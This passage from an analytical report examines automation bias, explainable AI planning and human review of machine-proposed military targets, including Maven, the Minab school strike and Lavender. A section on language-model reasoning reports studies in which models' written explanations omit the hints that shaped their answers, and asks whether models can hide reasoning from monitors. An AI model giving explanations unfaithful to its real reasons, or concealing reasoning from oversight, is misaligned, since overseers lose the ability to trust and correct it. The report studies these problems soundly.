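*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw an adviser's answer and could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether it was right.

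People who knew least about AI switched their answers after getting advice from an AI about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so these rates don't show how often people accepted bad advice. Some of the switching was sensible, since people who had done worse in practice switched more. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

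*What is Human in Judgment?* analyzes good and bad advice separately. It reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
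|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression and has higher percentages because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures also include rounds with correct advice, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice 20 out of about 258 times (7.8 per cent), and civilians 143 out of about 796 times (18.0 per cent). The regression also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, but these adjustments barely change the result.

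The 8.3 per cent figure is more useful for judging whether human approval is a safeguard, because it measures how often cadets changed their answer to follow a bad recommendation. But it leaves out cadets who had already answered wrongly and kept their answer after the AI agreed with them.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The reported total of 516 is so close to 524 that it probably includes rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's own answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer is counted as having rejected right advice.

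This could hide a large difference between the groups. Suppose participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, 77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians. Cadets would then have refused about 30 of the 59 corrections the AI offered them, or half, and civilians about 304 of 382, or 80 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

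The advice was also right only about half the time, even when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested. Anyone who could identify the aircraft without help would have done well to ignore it. Rejecting correct advice in a particular round therefore doesn't necessarily show prejudice against a reliable machine.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but AI background did not predict errors in the regression. Their military training may have helped, or they may have taken the task more seriously. Another possible explanation is that the civilians took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but three more years of seeing AI make mistakes could still have changed how people responded to its advice.

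### When the answer is harder to check

A commander choosing from a list of plans lacks several advantages that the cadets had. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but she may see the program's plans before she has thought of one herself. They also had only two possible answers, so a cadet who doubted that an aircraft was friendly knew that the alternative was hostile. A commander who doubts one plan still has to find a better one. The cadets could also compare the aircraft with a guide, but she has no comparable way to check which plan is right. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which a commander could easily make if the list left out a good plan.

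Being able to check the answer may matter most. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to identify enemies and civilians in images that flashed past, and then to decide whether to kill. Like the cadets, the participants answered before hearing a second opinion, which in this study came from a robot and was random. They still changed their minds in most cases when the robot disagreed. They could not look at the images again, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's opinion.

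Professionals also make large errors when they have more than two answers to choose from. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into diagnostic categories with an AI's suggestion on the screen. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right about 46 per cent of the time and the least experienced about 20 per cent.

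Language models give reasons for their recommendations, which could help people catch a bad recommendation or make it more convincing. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases, barely more than the 74 per cent of doctors using ordinary references, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of its good advice. Doctors were also misled by bad advice in a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who planted mistakes in a language model's advice on three of six cases. Those who saw the mistakes scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who saw sound advice, although all had received training in AI.

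There is less evidence about military officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were cadets. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow have surveyed cadets about AI in future wars, but attitudes are a poor predictor of whether someone will spot a fault in a plan. A better test would give some serving officers a mission and a list of plans with known faults, and give others the same mission with no list.

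### Whether a human check improves the result

Even a person who catches many bad recommendations can make the overall result worse by rejecting good ones. Suppose a share p of a program's plans are sound. The commander catches and corrects a share c of the bad plans, but wrongly rejects a share f of the sound ones. The share of good results is then:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If 90 per cent of a program's plans are sound, and a commander catches 60 per cent of the bad ones but rejects 8 per cent of the sound ones, she gets a good result 88.8 per cent of the time (82.8 points from sound plans she approves and 6 from bad plans she catches). Approving everything would have given 90 per cent. If only 70 per cent of the plans are sound, the same commander raises the share of good results from 70 to 82.4 per cent. She therefore has to be more selective about overruling a better program.

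Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

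The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains on average, but far fewer experiments tested them. In planning, a commander who picks one of three finished plans is making a decision, while an officer who reworks a program's draft is also creating something. The results therefore give some support to letting people edit plans, but none of these averages comes from military planning.

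A commander may also catch fewer errors as the program improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the commander in the example caught only 20 per cent of the bad plans, her checking would lower the share of good results to 84.8 per cent.

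These calculations give equal weight to rejecting a sound plan and approving a bad one. In 100 plans, the original commander catches six bad ones and rejects about seven sound ones. Her checking is well worth it if the bad plans would have killed civilians and the refusals only delay a strike by an hour, but it may not be if the delay leaves a radar working while her own aircraft are in range.

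## Explaining a plan that software has composed

A commander who knows why a program chose its plan can better judge when to overrule it. On a cloudy day, for example, the program's choice of missile makes sense if it picked the missile because the sensor works through cloud, but may not if it considered only range. But a plan is much harder to explain than a single answer, and a convincing explanation can persuade people to accept a bad plan.

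### Why a plan is harder to explain than a label

A program that labels an aircraft as hostile can show an officer the parts of the image that most influenced the label. The steps in a plan depend on one another, so the reason for one step may lie hours later. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) describe a program for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too high for the network to change its configuration.

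Other reasons do not appear in the plan. The map may show a ship taking a longer route, but not whether the reason is that the program predicts a submarine on the shorter one or that a rule keeps ships ten miles from a certain port.

A commander who asks "Why this plan?" is also asking why the program rejected all the others, and the coastal task force in the earlier example had about 22 billion plans to choose from. Telling her that the plan had the highest score explains little, because that is true of anything the program recommends. Fox and colleagues make the same complaint about a program that justifies an action by saying it brought the goal closer. A useful answer tells the commander something she doesn't already know, so it helps if she first says what she expected instead.

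### Asking about a named alternative

A contrastive explanation explains why the program chose this plan and not a named alternative. Tim Miller argued in a 2019 review of social science research that people who ask why usually have a contrast in mind, even if they do not state it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks and not shops, but the questioner probably wanted to know why he robbed anything. A commander who asks "why the northern route?" may likewise mean "why not the southern one?" or "why move at all?"

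Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. They classed 89.9 per cent as contrastive questions about a particular choice. However, 75 of the questions asked why the plan included some action, where the only alternative was to leave it out. A listener can read that contrast into almost any "why did you do that?", so fewer people may have had a definite alternative in mind than the 89.9 per cent figure suggests.

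Fox and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. The person picks a step in the plan and names the action she would have taken instead. The program keeps its plan up to that step, substitutes her action, replans the rest and compares the new plan with the original.

In one example, two rovers have to photograph an object, sample rock and soil, and send back the data. The program's plan takes 53 units of time and uses the first rover only to sample the rock. Someone might ask why the second rover did not take the rock sample. When the researchers rule out the first rover for that job and run the program again, the new plan takes 63 units, 10 more than the original.

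But the second rover now does everything, which raises the question of why the first is not used. When the researchers require the program to use the first rover somewhere in the plan, it adds a pointless journey. The program relies on the second rover because the first cannot reach the soil site and only the second has a suitable camera. The comparisons suggested these reasons but did not make them explicit.

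A program can also comply with a request without testing the idea behind it. If a commander asks it to send a frigate south, it may do so, then turn the ship round at once and resume the original plan. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding an immediate return, but the program could still go back a few steps later. Comparing the two plans would then measure the effect of a detour rather than the merit of attacking from the south. The commander would learn more by requiring the frigate to fire from the south.

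Replanning is usually quick enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions on standard problems, such as scheduling a space station's crew. For each problem, the median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds, although the slowest answer took nearly two minutes longer to find than the original plan. When the question removed an action, the program sometimes found no plan within the three minutes allowed. A commander could not tell from that failure alone whether her alternative was impossible or the program needed more time. She also could not tell whether a longer search would have improved a poor alternative.

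More recent work has extended the method. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies it to problems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities, such as a military plan that has to track fuel. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use conflicts between goals as reasons. Suppose a commander wants to silence the radar before dawn, use no crewed aircraft and keep every route away from a village. If she can have any two of these but not all three, they form a minimal conflict, and the program can report that she has to give one up and let her choose which.

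Large problems contain many conflicts. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, a task with 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways to resolve them. A person or program has to decide which of these to mention.

### Correcting the commander's picture of the situation

A plan may look wrong to a commander because the program has different information. For such cases, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the program compare its model with the commander's and look for the smallest change to hers that would make its plan the best available. A model here describes the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, changes and costs.

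Suppose a decoy team has to drive to a headland, and the program recommends the inland road.

| Route | Commander's model | Program's model |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 40 minutes | Closed |
| Inland road | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hill track | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |

She believes the coast road is open and 20 minutes faster than the recommended inland road. Learning that the coast road is closed is enough to make the inland road the best route in her model. If she learned only that the hill track takes 75 minutes, she would still prefer the coast road. The closure is therefore the smallest sufficient explanation, and the program can leave out the track's travel time.

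In symbols, let H be her model, π the program's plan, C(π, H) the cost of that plan in her model and C*(H) the cost of the best plan in her model. The program looks for the smallest set of changes E, all taken from its own model, such that

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

With the closure added, both sides equal 60 minutes. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise requires the plan to be the best one in the person's updated model.

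If she had asked "why not the coast road?", replanning would have shown that no plan could use it, but not necessarily why. Reconciliation gives her the reason without her having to ask the right question first.

The smallest explanation of a plan can become insufficient when the person receiving it learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a robot that may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. A person who knows none of this will accept the plan once told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered body, the plan will seem to lack a step, because nobody told them that tucking does both. The researchers therefore also define a longer explanation that remains sufficient whatever else the person learns from the program's model.

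A plan may also have several equally small explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value them differently. If a landslide blocks the coast road and an enemy gun covers it, either fact alone justifies taking the inland road. But a commander who hears only about the landslide may send a bulldozer to clear the coast road, unaware of the gun.

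Every correction also moves her model towards the program's. If engineers reopened the coast road an hour ago and nobody updated the data, the program will offer a false correction to her true belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting a person dispute the explanation and have the program's model corrected instead. This is an advantage over a score, because she can check a claim such as "the coast road is closed". But if she and the program share a mistake, the explanation will not reveal it, because it covers only the differences between their models.

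The method can also treat a disagreement about values as a mistake on her part, because a model includes goals and penalties as well as facts. Suppose she now knows the correct times, but the inland road runs through a village. She would accept a 30-minute delay to keep the trucks out of it, while the program's formula allows only five. With these penalties added, the inland road comes to 90 minutes for her and 65 for the program, compared with 75 for the hill track. The smallest correction to her model that favours the inland road is to lower the value she puts on avoiding the village. Seeing the program's number is useful to her, but here the program should adopt hers.

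Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the program has an accurate copy of the person's model, and that she can use that model to find the best plan as well as the program can. A commander could do that for three roads but not for 22 billion combinations. Even after the program had corrected every error in her model, she would have to trust it that no better plan existed. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up study with the same main title, acknowledges that people's cognitive abilities and unstated preferences make a mental model difficult to use, even when the program has one.

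### Gaps that both methods leave

Contrastive explanation depends on the commander having an alternative to name. She would naturally name her own first idea, but she may not have one if she saw the program's plans first. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, the airline pilots who accepted a complete route had little reason to ask about one further from the storm, because they had not considered that the forecast might be wrong.

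She also cannot get a proper comparison with an action the program does not have. Krarup and colleagues' method requires the person and the program to use the same names for actions and objects, and assumes that they have the same actions available. If the program's library has no action for waiting, the program cannot predict what would happen if she waited a day. Reconciliation has the same limit because it takes its corrections from the program's model. It might lead her to stop counting on waiting, but it could not show that waiting was the better plan.

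If the program reports that it can't represent waiting, she learns about a serious gap. If it translates "wait" into the nearest available action and gives a confident answer, she may think it has tested her idea. In Fouilhé and colleagues' design, the part that translates new goals is meant to return nothing when it cannot express one. They switched that part off for their experiment, so the results do not show how reliably it does this.

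Both methods also rely on the program's own predictions. If the simulation exaggerates the effect of jamming, the same error will make any alternative without jamming look worse. The commander could ask ten questions, get ten consistent answers and become more confident without any new evidence about the battle. An independent simulation would be a better check.

### What the wargame players wanted explained

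Clark and colleagues report that the teams in CSBA's wargames thought three kinds of information about a plan would be particularly useful:

- the communications a plan needed, and what the control system expected to be available
- a picture of the whole scheme of manoeuvre, including the sensors, weapons and command links
- how much each unit contributed to the plan's chance of success

Communications mattered because a plan that looked sound on a map could fail if it needed a radio link the enemy was likely to jam.

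Much of this information describes the plan without saying why the software chose it. Fox and colleagues treat description and explanation as separate tasks, and a commander can understand a manoeuvre clearly without knowing the reason for it. Still, she may need the description first, since she can't question a drone's role before she knows what it is supposed to do.

Each unit's contribution to a plan helps explain why the unit is included, and a program could estimate it by comparing the plan's chance of success with and without the unit. If a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success with a decoy and 50 per cent without it, the decoy adds 30 percentage points. This method fails when units can replace one another. If a plan has two jammers, its chance of success might stay at 80 per cent when either one is removed but drop to 40 per cent when both are. A program that tested the jammers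 one at a time would estimate that each adds nothing, yet a commander who removed both would halve her chance of success. The program would have to test some combinations of units too.

Clark and colleagues expect such information to make commanders less inclined to break up a force package and reassign its units. That would be good if commanders were removing units they did not understand. But the same information should sometimes lead a commander to break up a package, for example when a ship adds one percentage point and another mission needs it badly. A designer who judged explanations only by how many packages stayed intact would count that sensible change as a failure.

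McDowell and colleagues' fictional officer makes a simpler request when he asks the software for the main difference between two plans. It replies that one is more conservative, would achieve only part of the mission and has slightly higher expected casualties. The answer is short and useful, but it compares only plans already on his list.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

There is little experimental evidence about explained plans, and none of the experiments described here involved commanders. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 online participants 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. No plan could achieve all 19 goals, and the software had no access to the points each goal was worth. It could therefore identify which goals conflicted, but people had to decide which mattered most.

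One group chose questions from a fixed menu and received template answers. The other could ask a language model questions in ordinary language, and the model queried the planning software and worded the reply. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful but scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 against 20.5 for the menu group, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found this kind of explanation better than none. It therefore shows only that conversation did not clearly raise scores compared with a menu.

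People in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, but this may be because motivated people both ask more and plan better. The software had suggested 61.7 per cent of the group's questions. The researchers added suggestions because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions. This is a sensible aid for beginners, but it gives the software some influence over what people ask as well as over the plans. A commander is less likely to ask about waiting if the program suggests only questions about routes.

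People's ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation works. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of explanations by autonomous software, warns that people may prefer less effective explanations. It also cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding but made them better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. Contrastive explanations might therefore help an inquiry into a failed strike even if they had not helped the commander.

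The best-known test of explanations used simpler tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time.

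Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They point out that the earlier studies that reported better accuracy with explanations used an AI that was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it more would have helped.

The commander in the earlier example catches 60 per cent of bad plans and wrongly rejects 8 per cent of sound ones. Suppose persuasive explanations reduce those rates to 35 and 3 per cent. If 90 per cent of the program's plans are sound, her share of good results rises from 88.8 to 90.8 per cent. If only 70 per cent are sound, it falls from 82.4 to 78.4 per cent. An evaluator who tested the explanations only with a good program would miss this decline.

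Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for each of the two most likely answers. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice, probably because it reminded them that there was an alternative. But in the main experiment it did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither did explanations written by a person. The book reviews were a partial exception to the harm from explanations, because people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes were easier to spot in the reviews, which is a reason for caution about planning, where mistakes can be very hard to spot.

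Later experiments had similar results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people did not follow the AI in about half of the cases when it was right, and followed it in about a third of the cases when it was wrong. Written explanations misled people without AI experience most often, while bar charts were more misleading for people with experience. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely, and proposes giving supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is too low.

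Showing the evidence may be safer than showing an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. The correlations are weak, and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at evidence. But some participants took faulty logic in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable. A planning display could help people check both the evidence and the reasoning by linking a claim such as "the coast road is closed" to the time-stamped photograph that supports it.

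### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any plan, but the reason may have little to do with how the model produced the plan. Researchers test this by adding a cue that influences the model's answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

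Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also leave out some of what influenced the answer. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

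These tests may underestimate how much a model's written reasoning reveals on harder problems, because a model needs little reasoning to copy an answer from a hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Composing a plan for thirty drones may be that hard. But the model could still base the decision to attack at all on a familiar pattern in its training data, and might never write that down.

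Fouilhé and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having separate planning software work out the conflicts and using the language model only to put them into words. A staff officer could then compare the wording with the software's output. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the failures, it asked for clarification unnecessarily or replied without consulting the planning software when it should have. They did not measure the accuracy of its summaries of the answers, which matters more to a commander who reads only the summary.

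When a language model composes the plan, a staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose the model recommends the inland road and gives the closure of the coast road as its reason. Because the model's answers vary, the staff can run it 20 times with the coast road closed and 20 times with it open. If the model recommends the inland road 18 times with the coast road closed and 17 times with it open, the closure explains almost nothing. If it recommends the inland road only 3 times with the coast road open, the closure clearly matters, although it may not be the only reason.

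## Approving machine-made targets and plans in war

A staff that approves hundreds of targets a day can't run its software 20 times to test one stated reason. The United States and Israel have both used targeting software in wars fought at about that pace. Most of what outsiders know about how people reviewed the output comes from officials and officers who spoke anonymously. The two militaries' public statements mainly cover who may approve a strike, and contain almost nothing about how long reviews take or how often reviewers refuse.

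### What Maven proposes

Denzel's planners in Japan drafted their campaign plan on Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video, and people confirm or correct the labels. A user can then select a target, and an algorithm ranks the units that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

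Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a similar account at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said users could now go from a target to a course of action to a strike in one system, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). These courses of action cover only which unit attacks, from which direction and with what munitions, not whether the attack serves the campaign.

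Maven can therefore offer targets, rank them and propose ways to strike them. Press accounts disagree about how much of this work language models did in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which language models scanned and summarised documents but could not yet suggest strategies. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over how the military may use Claude, so a staff's experience with one model may soon be of little use in judging its replacement.

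The official position is that people approve everything. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he told reporters that people were always in the loop, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Both statements may well be true, but they do not establish whether approval was nominal, because a nominal approval also comes from a person with the authority to refuse.

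### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, which found possible targets and passed strike requests up the chain of command for approval. The best-known figure on Maven comes from exercises in which, Probasco reports, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American history.

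Probasco's team interviewed people in the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, and watched one exercise. She writes about how the Army developed the software and deliberately withholds operational details, so it is hard to tell whether 20 people checked each target as carefully as the larger staff had. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which tests speed and coordination reasonably well but is a poor test of whether anyone would notice that a proposed target was a school.

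Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could already complete a digital target pass in under a minute.

### How much time each target gets

The average time for a review is simple to calculate:

seconds per review = (reviewers × 3,600) / (proposals an hour × reviews per proposal)

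At 1,000 proposals an hour, a commander who reviewed them all alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each, or 36 if two people had to review every target. Two thousand people would have two hours for each, although most of the Iraq cell's staff were probably doing other work.

The 1,000-an-hour figure is a goal. Official counts and press reports from the Iran war give actual rates, but for strikes instead of proposals.

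| Period in 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, from 28 February | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| Next 26 days | About 7,500 | About 290 |

One person approving every strike on the first day, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each. If people rejected any proposals, there were more proposals than strikes. But much of the review took place before the war. Albergotti's sources say people would normally review such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

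Suppose, with invented staffing figures, that 20 reviewers worked 12 hours a day for two days on 1,000 targets. They would have about 29 minutes per target, or just under 10 minutes per review if each target needed three separate reviews. That may be enough time to notice a football pitch and painted walls in a recent photograph, but it doesn't help if the photograph is seven years old and nobody asks for a newer one.

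### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

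People had classified this target as a military site years earlier, and staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, so Maven did not discover it. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation said that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. They did not specify whether the software or the staff made the recommendation, so the case shows at most that Maven helped people sort a list they already had.

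In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the list and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. By September, officials involved in the investigation were also blaming overreliance on AI, because some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Both explanations can be true, since a reviewer who believes the software checks the age of the data has less reason to check it herself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

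Another account points away from automation bias. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, though it is unclear whether that platform was Maven. If the account is right, people overrode at least one correct machine warning because they were in a hurry.

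The number of articles on Minab makes the evidence look broader than it is. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes its account of the investigation to Bloomberg, and the same account appeared in the Los Angeles Times, so the two articles do not confirm each other.

Official findings are still incomplete. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Lawmakers said the American investigator submitted a first report in April. A U.S. official told Cohen that the delay since then was because of failures going back years that needed more examination. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's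 advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system called Lavender. They said it rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and felt he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

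If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women among them. A male rescue worker, or a man who shared a militant's name, would pass the check no matter how long the officer spent on it.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that no one was approved for attack solely for being listed in it. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

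Later accounts don't fully support either side. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group based on known ones. This is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it used AI to identify militants, although the officer stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, the New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might kill up to 20 civilians. That supports +972's account of permissive rules, but not necessarily its account of 20-second reviews. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has treated Lavender as an aid to analysts rather than a machine that issues kill lists. This reading is fair if analysts did the checks the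 directives required. Both accounts could be partly right, since the six officers may have described cases in which people didn't follow the directives.

Gospel, a related Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. That is more than 700 times the earlier rate, and no army could increase its number of reviewers by a similar factor.

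But the number of targets doesn't fully explain the 20-second reviews. The officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day, and 60 reviews of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, though he may have had a lot of other work. +972's sources also said the reviews were short because superiors did not consider junior militants worth much staff time. If so, a program that produced targets more slowly would not have led to longer reviews.

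### Why reviewers tend to confirm

Goals for speed and volume put pressure on reviewers to approve targets even when nobody orders them to. In an earlier +972 article, from November 2023, a source who had worked with Gospel said staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. In the Iran war, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this shortened the time for finalising targets. A reviewer who delayed a target that week would therefore also have delayed the plan.

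An individual reviewer may also have little to gain from objecting. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a target is wrong. A reviewer loses 1 unit of reputation for an unfounded objection and 100 for approving a wrong target if she alone takes the blame. She should object, because her expected loss is 0.98 from objecting and 2 from approving. If five people sign and share the blame equally, her expected loss from approving falls to 0.4, so she does better to approve. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen when reviewers share the blame for a wrong target and an objector alone is blamed for delay.

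The evidence about careers is less direct. Cohen reports that a 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment angered the White House by contradicting President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and that the agency's director later lost his job. The assessment came after the strikes and was not a refusal to approve them, but officers could reasonably conclude that reporting unwelcome findings is risky.

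Earlier reviews make later ones seem less necessary. Suppose 5 per cent of the sites on a target list are wrong, and each review catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones without rejecting any sound ones. After three independent reviews, about 1.4 in every 1,000 remaining sites are wrong. If the second and third reviewers only consult the same database as the first, they catch nothing new, and about 16 in 1,000 are wrong. A commander who sees three signatures can't tell whether the reviews were independent.

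Minab appears to have been a case of this kind. In a July 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators cited press reports that reviewers looked at the site several more times after 2019 but nobody updated the database. In a separate letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what happens next.

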